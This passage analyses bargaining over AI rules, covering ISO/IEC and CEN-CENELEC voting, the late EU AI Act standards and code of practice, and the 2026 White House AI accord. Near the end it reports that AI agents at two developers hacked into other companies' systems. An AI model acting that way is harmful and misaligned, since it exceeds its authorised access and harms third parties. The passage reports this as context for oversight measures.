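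Antitrust law tends to have the same effect. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce discussion suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. But companies run the greatest legal risk in private talks, including the kind of back channel Pruitt describes.

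## Who drafts and who votes in standards bodies

Competitors can talk more safely inside a standards organisation than in a private meeting, but they must follow its rules. These rules determine who drafts the text, who can change it and how many votes it needs to pass. Two parties with the same contacts and alternatives can therefore have very different amounts of bargaining power.

### What the right to draft is worth

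In the strictness example, the reluctant, moderate and keen parties prefer levels of 2, 6 and 8, and each gets 0 without a standard. Suppose the keen party writes the text and the others can only accept or refuse it. If all three must agree, the keen party can set a level of at most 4, because the reluctant party would refuse anything stricter. If two votes are enough, the keen party can set the level at 8, because the moderate party would still gain 16 and vote yes, and the reluctant party would be outvoted.

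| Who drafts | All three must accept | Two must accept | Two must accept, and anyone can amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant party | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Moderate party | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Keen party | 4 | 8 | 6 |

When the parties can freely amend the draft, it no longer matters who writes it. Two of the three parties prefer 6 to any lower level, and two prefer it to any higher one, so the final text sets the level at 6.

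*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) showed that a drafter who can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal gains more when the others' fallback is worse. For example, if having no standard left each party worse off by 2, the reluctant party would accept a level of up to 4.8.

Real standards bodies allow amendments, but not at every stage. The two main international bodies are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its electrical counterpart. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, announced that a single rulebook for both would apply from 5 October 2026. Under the new rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), whoever proposes a standard nominates the project leader and should supply a first working draft if possible. The proposal needs support from two-thirds of the voting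 P-members, the national standards bodies that participate actively in the committee. At least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also provide experts.

Those experts can then suggest changes, but each change takes work, and whatever nobody has time to rewrite stays in. By the final ballot, the text is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because nobody can alter its substance and members cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes.

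### Who decides that there is consensus

Before the first ballot, an ISO/IEC committee has to reach consensus. This means general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are important. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but if they fail, the work can continue, and the opponents can only appeal.

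A chair can therefore have a good deal of power without casting a vote. Suppose 60 experts are discussing a test, and the only two from frontier developers object to it. The chair could treat the two as an important interest, because their companies would have to run the test, or as just two of the 60 experts.

Opposition also counts as sustained only if somebody expresses it at minuted meetings and keeps it up, which favours organisations with the resources to attend. Suppose a committee has five working groups, each taking up 25 working days a year. A large developer can cover all 125 days with one engineer, while a consumer group with two employees would need more than a quarter of their combined time. The US engineers who avoided standards meetings with Huawei after its listing also gave up the influence that comes from attending.

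### How many votes it takes to block a standard

An ISO/IEC draft passes a ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Each country has one vote, so Luxembourg counts as much as China. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes submitted without technical comments. A country without an expert to explain its objection therefore cannot help block a draft.

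Suppose 30 P-members vote and nobody else does. Eight votes against are enough to block the draft, because they are more than a quarter of the votes, even though 22 members (73%) support it. If 20 countries outside the committee also vote, all in favour, eight votes against are only 16% of the total. The opponents then need 11 P-members to bring support among P-members below two-thirds. Outsiders can also block a draft that all 30 P-members support. If 11 outsiders vote against it and no other outsiders vote, they cast 27% of the votes. Both sides therefore have a reason to seek votes from countries that took no part in the drafting.

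CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, give larger countries more weight. Under the rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a CEN draft needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have 65% of the population of all the countries voting. When the European Commission has requested a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all 34 national members and once for the 29 from the EU, Norway and Iceland.

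If all 29 countries vote, they represent about 456 million people. Germany and France have a third of that population, which is not quite enough to block a draft. If Austria joins them, the other 26 countries have 64.7% of the population, and the draft fails in the count of the 29. Small countries can block a draft through the other condition. The 14 smallest have 9% of the population, but if they all vote against, only 15 of the 29 (52%) are in favour.

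Neither coalition would defeat the draft immediately, because it would still pass in the count of all 34. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* treats such a result as pending. The technical committee discusses it, then the Technical Board, where each member has one delegate. If the board finds no consensus, its delegates from the 29 take a final weighted vote. The blocking countries therefore have to stay united through several more weeks of talks. In the first coalition, Austria could use those weeks to ask both sides for concessions.

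Britain, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia make up the rest of the 34. They can vote, but the 29 can adopt a requested standard even if all five object.

CENELEC gives members fixed voting weights instead of weighting by population, and a draft needs 71% of the weighted votes and a simple majority of members. Germany, France and Austria would have 68 of the 333 weighted votes held by the 29, but they would need 97 to block a draft. Italy's 29 votes would bring them to exactly 97, and the combined 30 votes of Poland and Malta would also be enough. A joint committee such as the one for AI uses the rules of whichever organisation leads on a draft. The committee can transfer the lead by simple majority if it thinks the content suits the other organisation better. A majority may therefore be able to choose which voting rules a minority must use to block a draft.

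### Why commercial stakes slow consensus

In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) examined how these conflicts affect speed at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The chairs of its working groups judge whether there is "rough consensus" instead of holding formal votes. Between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from an academic network to a commercial one, the task force took longer and longer to finish standards.

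Simcoe measured commercial involvement using the email addresses of people who wrote to each working group's mailing list, and compared proposed standards with documents that the organisation publishes without endorsing them as standards, which give companies less to fight over. Proposed standards took longer in groups with more commercial involvement, but the other documents showed little sign of this pattern. If commercial groups had been slow only because their subjects were harder, both kinds of document should have taken longer.

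In Simcoe's model, a member with a stake in one design accepts another only if it is good enough to make up for the loss. Suppose a committee considers one new proposal a month, and its technical quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If a company with its own favourite design accepts only proposals above 50, the committee waits two months on average. If more revenue depends on the choice and the company insists on a score above 90, the average wait is ten months. The longer wait produces a better standard, but a safety standard that arrives eight months later may come too late for a generation of models.

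### Winning support outside the committee

Members can also prepare their positions outside the standards body. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, studied 3GPP, the partnership that writes the technical specifications for mobile-phone networks. Many of its members also belonged to industry consortia, where companies discuss related technologies. Leiponen followed companies over several years and found that they contributed more to the specifications when they took part in consortia and had connections there to other 3GPP members. A company with a strong interest in a specification may both join more consortia and propose more changes, so these ties probably explain only part of the difference.

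The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could matter even if governments ignored its documents. The three companies could use it to agree on a position before they sent experts to an official committee. Smaller developers would then face a text that already had three powerful supporters.

How a country organises its standards bodies can matter in the same way. *The New Global Rulers* (Büthe and Mattli, 2011) reports a survey of American and European companies about their experience with international standards. In most European countries, a single national body gathers the views of industry and takes them to ISO and IEC. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and its companies often learn of international proposals later than European companies do. European companies reported more success in influencing product standards, although American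 companies did not lack money or expertise.

In financial reporting, the positions are reversed. The United States has one dominant body for accounting standards, while Europe's arrangements are more fragmented, and American companies had the advantage in the international talks. This makes it less likely that Europeans are simply better at standards diplomacy. For AI, it suggests that a country with few developers could have considerable influence in ISO and IEC if its companies, regulators and researchers agreed on a position early. In 2023, the two bodies' joint committee on AI, formed in 2017, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within organisations.

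Members who cannot get their way may leave and set up a rival standard. In 1988, computer makers split into two camps over the Unix operating system, one led by AT&T and Sun and the other founded by competitors who feared those two would control Unix. In *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues (1995) tried to predict which camp each of nine companies would join. They assumed that a company prefers a large alliance but dislikes sharing it with rivals, especially close ones.

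Nine companies can divide between two camps in 256 ways, including the case where all of them join the same one. In the model, only two of these divisions are stable, meaning that no company would want to switch sides by itself. One of the two matched the actual choices of eight of the nine companies. The model used no information about who could talk to whom or how anyone voted. But this is a single case, analysed after the event, and the model does not explain why one stable division came about and not the other. If the same motives apply in AI, the developers that compete most closely are the most likely to back different standards.

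### The late standards for the EU AI Act

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The work went to their joint committee, JTC 21. Each country sends one delegation, normally of no more than three people, which is supposed to take account of everyone affected. Experts appointed by the national bodies write the drafts in working groups. They serve in a personal capacity, though many work for companies.

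In *Bias Baked In* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members of the committee, JTC 21, came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Countries vote only after the experts have written the text, which weakens the usual defence that companies have the expertise and countries have the votes. CEN-CENELEC responds in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation and has a group to help under-represented interests take part. Organisations that represent consumers and other interests can send observers and experts, but have no vote.

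The first deadline was April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives the extended deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU put it at August 2026. The committee missed both dates, partly because the task was large. The Commission had asked for standards on ten subjects more than a year before the Act was final.

Existing international standards were only a partial substitute. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido et al., 2024) explains that they focus largely on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The drafters therefore had to turn broad legal principles into technical requirements, working by consensus. Simcoe's results suggest that the commercial stakes would have slowed them further, though nobody has measured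 this for JTC 21.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up drafting by having JTC 21 set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could still comment, and every draft would still go out for public enquiry, a 12-week consultation that includes a vote. But if that vote was positive, the committee could skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. Normally, a committee may skip the final vote only if it has accepted no technical changes. The new procedure therefore gave the small group something close to the take-it-or-leave-it power in the strictness example.

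The law firm CMS reports that critics thought this weakened the principle of consensus, and that some of the drafters expected it to seriously harm standardisation. Supporters argued that it balanced urgency with transparency, and CEN and CENELEC called it exceptional and temporary. The first finished standard, on quality management, did get a final vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* adds that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the start. All the other standards the Commission requested were still in development in October 2026.

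Outsiders have found it hard to judge who influenced which parts of the EU's AI standards, partly because CEN and CENELEC's rules say working documents should stay within the bodies involved. In November 2026, after an inquiry, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the process more open. More openness would let critics check whether companies' proposals prevail, which they cannot tell from a count of seats.

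The late standards have already helped to postpone the high-risk rules once, but further delay may not do so again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. If the drafts are late again, companies will have to meet the Act's requirements without the presumption of conformity that a finished standard brings. Legislators could postpone the rules a second time, but a company that counts on this is taking a risk.

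### How independent chairs wrote the EU code of practice

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began in August 2025. This was too soon for formal standards, and the Commission had still not requested any by October 2026. The Act provides instead for a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers, to write it. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, a contributor to *Trust but Verify*.

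Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on the drafts, but none had a vote. The chairs therefore had more control over the wording than the chair of an ISO committee would. Their control was still limited, because the Commission and the member states had to find the code adequate and the companies could refuse to sign. The Act weakened the companies' position by letting the Commission impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

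| Version | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | An outline with open questions and six types of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft | December 2024 | More detailed measures |
| Third draft | March 2025 | 18 commitments; four risks that every signatory must assess, with discrimination moved to an optional list |
| Final code | July 2025 | 12 commitments in three separate chapters; the same four risks and a process for identifying others |

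The four risks are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ten of the 12 commitments concern safety and security and apply only to the developers of the most capable models. The other two cover transparency and copyright.

The drafters' wording leaves much to later interpretation. One commitment requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking its risks, and to give the people in charge enough money, staff and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for this, based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries, but it appeared more than a year after the first companies had signed the code. Influencing such guidance may matter almost as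 much as influencing the code.

### Who signed, and what a refusal costs

The signatories the Commission listed in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It could do this because the code was divided into separate chapters; with a single text, it would have had to accept the copyright rules or reject the safety rules too. Meta refused to sign any chapter. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

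A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code. It can also expect more requests for information from the Commission. The same applies to xAI for transparency and copyright. Signatories can point to the code instead, and the Commission promised to treat them as acting in good faith if they had not implemented everything in the first year. The Commission can also consider their commitments under the code when it sets fines.

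The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose it since 2 August 2026. For Meta, 3% of 2024 revenue would be about $4.9 billion. Signatories that break the Act face the same maximum, so the cost of refusing to sign comes from any added risk of a fine and the extra paperwork. If refusing raised the chance of the largest fine by one percentage point, Meta's expected fines would rise by about $49 million. A company of that size could easily accept these costs to avoid the commitments.

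Signing the code also brings less than following a formal standard would, because the code gives no presumption of conformity and a signatory may still have to prove that it complies. The Commission could make refusal less attractive by requesting a standard that does give one. The other companies did not need Meta's consent and signed without it. Like the developers that stay out of a costly standard, Meta may benefit from the safety work of those who signed.

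### Did industry influence weaken the code?

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argue in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. The developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while many other participants could do little more than comment in large online meetings. Reporters Without Borders left the process after the third draft because it thought the text did too little to protect access to reliable information.

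Despite the complaint about access, there are good reasons to consult developers closely. The Act gives them a special role by letting the AI Office invite them to help draw up codes, with civil society and academics in support. Developers also know which tests are feasible, and a code that none of them signed would have achieved little. But these reasons do not explain why others had so little opportunity to answer what the companies told the chairs.

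Moving discrimination to an optional list is the clearest sign that the critics may be right. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested against the change. But the change also had a legal basis, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. Developers had reason to resist outside evaluation of the most capable models, but the same drafts kept it as a requirement, with some exceptions. Energy use is also disputed. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible gaps between the Act and a related code, including on the reporting of energy consumption.

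Industry critics make the opposite complaint. If Meta is right that the code goes beyond the Act, the chairs used their drafting power to add duties that legislators never approved. Both complaints may be partly correct, since the code could be too strict on some subjects and too weak on others. The drafts cannot show how far the risk that companies would not sign changed the text, because the chairs could have softened a measure in advance even if no company threatened to refuse.

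## How US companies and the White House reached the 2026 accord

Six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after the administration had spent four months considering stronger measures and dropping or weakening them. The head of one of the companies reportedly wrote the draft, and the accord was not based on any law. In the EU, by contrast, independent chairs wrote the code of practice under an existing law.

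The accord, a White House statement from December and the executives' public remarks are on record. Accounts of private calls and drafts come almost entirely from unnamed people, some of whom had a side in the dispute. Most of the coverage draws on a few reports by Politico, Semafor, The Wall Street Journal and The Information, so a claim that appears in ten outlets may come from only one or two people.

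### May and June: how long the government may look

In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order under which developers would voluntarily share advanced models with the government before launch. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, report that one version gave the government up to 90 days, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. OpenAI and Anthropic both discussed the order with officials. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, saying publicly that the order could have been "a blocker".

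Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* gives two versions of what happened. Politico and others reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks phoned him that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation. Sacks had begun to worry that the review could one day become mandatory, although the draft expressly ruled that out. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump. Musk and Meta replied that the two men had spoken to him only after the decision.

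Trump signed a slimmed-down order in June. Over the following months, senior officials met almost daily to plan further safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Any review of models before release remained voluntary.

### July and August: two designs for an industry body

In July the Google scientist Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which help fund it and have seats on its board. It answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted in favour of the idea the same month.

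White House officials took up a proposal for a new body that would test advanced AI models for risks before wide release. According to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, which relays Politico's reporting, they presented a version to Trump in mid-August and separately to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Trump and Zuckerberg spoke by phone on 17 August. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan, which would mean he was trying to block a regulator. Another person said that he did not ask Trump to change course but wanted any appointees to share Trump's light-touch approach, which would mean he was trying to influence who ran it. Zuckerberg was clearer in public, arguing in an August essay that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China, according to Mint's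 *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*.

On 21 August Sacks proposed an alternative on his podcast and said that Musk supported it. He based it on the Motion Picture Association, which runs the voluntary US film ratings. Sacks argued that the association's standards had prevented harsher government action. He compared the FINRA version to a licensing office where models would queue to be tested.

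Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run either body. The dispute was over how much authority the government would lend the body and which companies would control it.

### September: the federal plan stalls

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation. Trump never signed it. The Information reported that the draft had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Wall Street Journal attributes the outcome to objections that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang each raised with Trump in separate meetings, according to a Korean-language summary by 정 (2026), *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*. They reportedly feared that the body would concentrate influence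 in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both explanations may be right, since outsiders can more easily sway a president whose own advisers disagree.

The three companies the objectors worried about were already talking to each other. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay calling for joint standards and limits on the pace of development. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

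On 24 September The Information reported the planned body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight of the authority, but went ahead without it when the executive order stalled. They have not said what the authority could do to a member that broke the rules.

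They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it does not appear to have launched by early December. It might still get some official standing. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the White House's AI task force, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation.

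The six companies that would sign the accord had different aims that September.

| Company | What its leaders wanted |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Joint standards and limits on pace, with government help |
| OpenAI | Common national and international standards, with the United States in the lead |
| Google | An industry-funded standards body under government supervision |
| Meta | Each company to set its own pace, and no policy that delays releases |
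| Nvidia | No pause in development, and reportedly no new regulator |
| xAI | Unclear: Musk reportedly opposed the FINRA-style body, but has also sided with those who want more caution |

### From the state dinner to the signatures

On 24 September, the day The Information published the authority's name, Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Gold (2026) first reported in Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the accord grew out of Zuckerberg's conversation with Johnson. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With* (2026), the two talked about concerns over AI regulation. Zuckerberg then discussed a set of principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before their next meeting with Trump. Huang helped persuade them to support it.

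These details are better supported than most in the story. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, counts three unnamed sources for Semafor's account and five for Politico's. Zuckerberg is the main author in all the accounts, but they differ on how much others contributed. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. According to Business Insider's version, summarised in 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, Johnson also worked on it. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

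The executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September, five days after the dinner. Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several people who attended but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos.

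The accord is one page of about 300 words, and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of it. The signatories commit to four layers of control and promise to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to the text, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord originally had no dates or penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding".

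### The December deadlines

The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The task force met the signatories on 3 December, and the White House published the dates they had agreed. The White House statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

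| Layer of control | Deadline | What the deadline leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking | A plan by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
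| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must be finished |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports | A first review by 31 January 2027 | Whether it will meet on time |

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies will only "aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the pledges are still voluntary. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before its auditor had examined any models, by forming a team, hiring the auditor and announcing a plan.

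### Who could talk to whom

The table shows the communication network shortly before the dinner and at the time of the lunch. Two people marked "None reported" may still have spoken. The heads of these companies know each other, and Lowenkron and Sullivan's *Tech titans, Trump fete China's Xi Jinping at lavish state dinner* lists OpenAI's Sam Altman among the dinner guests too.

| Link | Before 24 September | By 29 September | Evidence |
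|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with each other | Open | Open | OpenAI's public statement |
| Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk, each with Trump | Open | Open | Unnamed sources, then a public lunch |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with the White House | Open, mostly through officials | Open, with Trump at the lunch | Unnamed sources, then a public lunch |
| Zuckerberg with Huang, on a common text | None reported | Open | Unnamed sources |
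| Zuckerberg with Johnson, on a common text | None reported | Open | Unnamed sources |
| Meta and Nvidia with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on a common text | None reported | Open | Unnamed sources, then the signatures |

Before the dinner, the network was roughly a line, with Meta and Nvidia at one end, the White House in the middle, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at the other end. Zuckerberg's draft connected the two ends directly. In the running example, such a link raises the Myerson value of both ends and lowers that of the middle.

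This prediction is only partly right. A text that both groups could sign appeared within days of the new link. But there is no sign that the White House lost by it, since Trump could present the accord as his own achievement. The two groups also do not seem to have gained equally, because the text omits the limits on pace and the standards body that Amodei and Hassabis had asked for. The network helps explain why an agreement became possible, but not its terms.

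### Five explanations for a weak text

| Explanation | What it predicts | Facts that fit | Facts that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the president | Plans change after private talks with Trump | The May order and the federal body both stalled after such talks | Senior officials with access wanted more oversight and lost |
| The right to draft | The text lies close to what the drafter wants | Nothing in the accord delays a release | Huang and officials also shaped the text |
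| A veto | The text is no stricter than the least willing signatory accepts | The plan that three companies made without Meta is more demanding | Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and the accord went ahead |
| The threat of legislation | Companies promise more when a law looks likelier | The deadlines followed Democratic election victories | In September a federal law looked unlikely |
| A shared interest in a weak text | Quick agreement with little dispute | One page in five days | Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for more |

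Access to Trump is the easiest explanation to overrate, though it is the most popular in the press. The White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent could reach him as easily as anyone, and according to 정 both wanted stronger oversight. But Zuckerberg and Huang had the advantage of recommending what Trump already favoured. He had argued that slowing AI development would help China, and on 14 September he dismissed fears about AI as the latest hoax. Trump, by one account, initiated his August call with Zuckerberg, and the plan for a regulator was still under review weeks later.

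Access may have mattered more through its effect on what the other companies could expect without an accord. While a federal standards body was still possible, a company that wanted strict rules could wait for it. Once plans for that body stalled, the fallback was no federal standard at all, and a thin voluntary text was better than that. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a drafter can get more when the others have a worse fallback.

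Meta drafted the accord and was probably also among its least willing signatories, so it is hard to separate the effect of its right to draft from that of its veto. The strictness example suggests checking how close the final text was to Meta's ideal. A reluctant party that writes the text gets its ideal, but if a keen party writes it, the reluctant one gets the strictest text it will accept. Zuckerberg promoted the accord himself and presented it at the lunch, which suggests the text was close to his ideal, though he might have promoted a text he disliked to avoid a worse one. The drafts are not public, so nobody outside the talks can compare the first version with the last.

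The best evidence for a veto is the contrast between the accord and the Standards Authority, which both involve Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These three companies planned common tests, incident reporting and certified auditors for the authority without Meta and Nvidia. The accord, which Meta and Nvidia also signed, is one page long and leaves each company to design its own controls. The comparison is imperfect because the authority exists only as a plan, and strict rules are easy to plan.

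A company's veto also depends on whether the others think they need its signature. They evidently did not think they needed Microsoft's or Amazon's, even though both develop frontier models. Meta's was harder to do without because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the draft, Huang's support and Trump's attention. Zuckerberg said he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which in practice meant one that Meta could accept.

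Companies may have signed because of the threat of legislation, which would fit Sacks's argument about film ratings and the conversation with Johnson. But the senators' attempt to pass a law was already going badly in September. Companies that mainly wanted to prevent legislation would also have had little reason to sign a text that mentions it as a possibility, although that mention commits nobody to anything.

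The threat grew in November, when Democrats won the midterm elections. Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, connects the panel's cancellation to the anti-AI election results. A month later the signatories accepted deadlines. The timing suggests a link to the elections, but the task force had been working to a 120-day schedule since before then and might have obtained the same deadlines anyway.

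A shared interest in a weak text explains well why the accord was reached quickly, but it fits Amodei poorly. He signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks, by contrast, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. A party that wants strict rules may sign weak ones because they are the only rules on offer. Antitrust law may also partly explain why the accord sets no limits on pace, regardless of who drafted it.

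The most plausible account combines three of these explanations. Private objections helped remove the federal alternative, the need for Meta's signature limited how strict the text could be, and Zuckerberg's draft made it much less strict than Meta would have accepted. The first explanation relies on unnamed sources and the third on a guess about what Meta would have accepted, so the second is the most secure.

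An advantage based on access to one politician may not last. *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*, another Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times, reports that people inside Meta wonder whether its outreach leaned too far towards Republicans now that Democrats have gained in Congress. If Congress reopens the accord's terms, somebody else will probably draft the next version.

### Can the industry regulate itself?

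Supporters of the accord can point out that it includes companies that stricter agreements have failed to attract. Meta, which rejected the EU code of practice, and xAI, which signed only part of it, have now promised outside audits and board oversight. A modest rule that covers Meta may prevent more accidents than a strict one that leaves it out. The companies also know their own systems best. They agreed in five days, while the EU's formal standards are years late.

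The four layers arguably also address a real failure. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began doing this. Under the accord, an internal team and an outside auditor would report to a board committee, which would make it harder for an executive to keep a warning from the directors.

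The main criticism is that large companies have written terms they can easily meet. OpenAI had already agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its models, and the accord lets each company hire its own auditor. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has also criticised it. The usual comparison with FINRA makes the industry's plans look better than they are. Unlike FINRA, which answers to a government agency, the Standards Authority would answer to nobody outside the industry. FINRA also has little to do with approving new investment products, so its record is a poor guide to whether an industry body would hold back a dangerous model.

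One reply is that it is normal to begin with easy terms. The companies added dates within ten weeks, and they could later agree on what an audit must cover. The Standards Authority could fill part of the gap by certifying auditors, so that a company could not just hire the most lenient one. But three of the companies that need auditing would then help decide who is qualified to audit them. This reply will be stronger if the first audits lead a company to change or delay a planned release.

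Another criticism is that the rules favour whoever writes them. Huang, Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly made this criticism of the federal standards body, and Vice President JD Vance warned that calls for regulation could be a Trojan horse for companies that would benefit from it. The same suspicion can apply to a text that Meta and Nvidia prepared. If the four layers cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, the expense would barely affect Google, but a start-up with a budget of $50 million would spend a fifth of it on them.

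For now the accord places no burden on start-ups, because it binds only the companies that signed it. The objection would become serious if Congress made the four layers mandatory for every developer. Lawmakers could avoid most of the problem with a revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53.

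## The United States, China and the parties between them

Zuckerberg and Johnson discussed AI rules at the state dinner during a visit that also produced an agreement between the United States and China. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. In the running example, A and C can deal with each other only through B, whereas the American and Chinese governments now talk directly. American and Chinese companies have much less contact with each other.

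### Who can talk to whom

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Official talks on AI safety had stopped for two years (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) says this round took place within the two countries' regular trade talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date of the next round, but no results appear to have come out by early December.

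| Channel | Dates | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| The two presidents | Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November 2026; next due at the December G20 summit | The AI dialogue and a spoken understanding on military AI |
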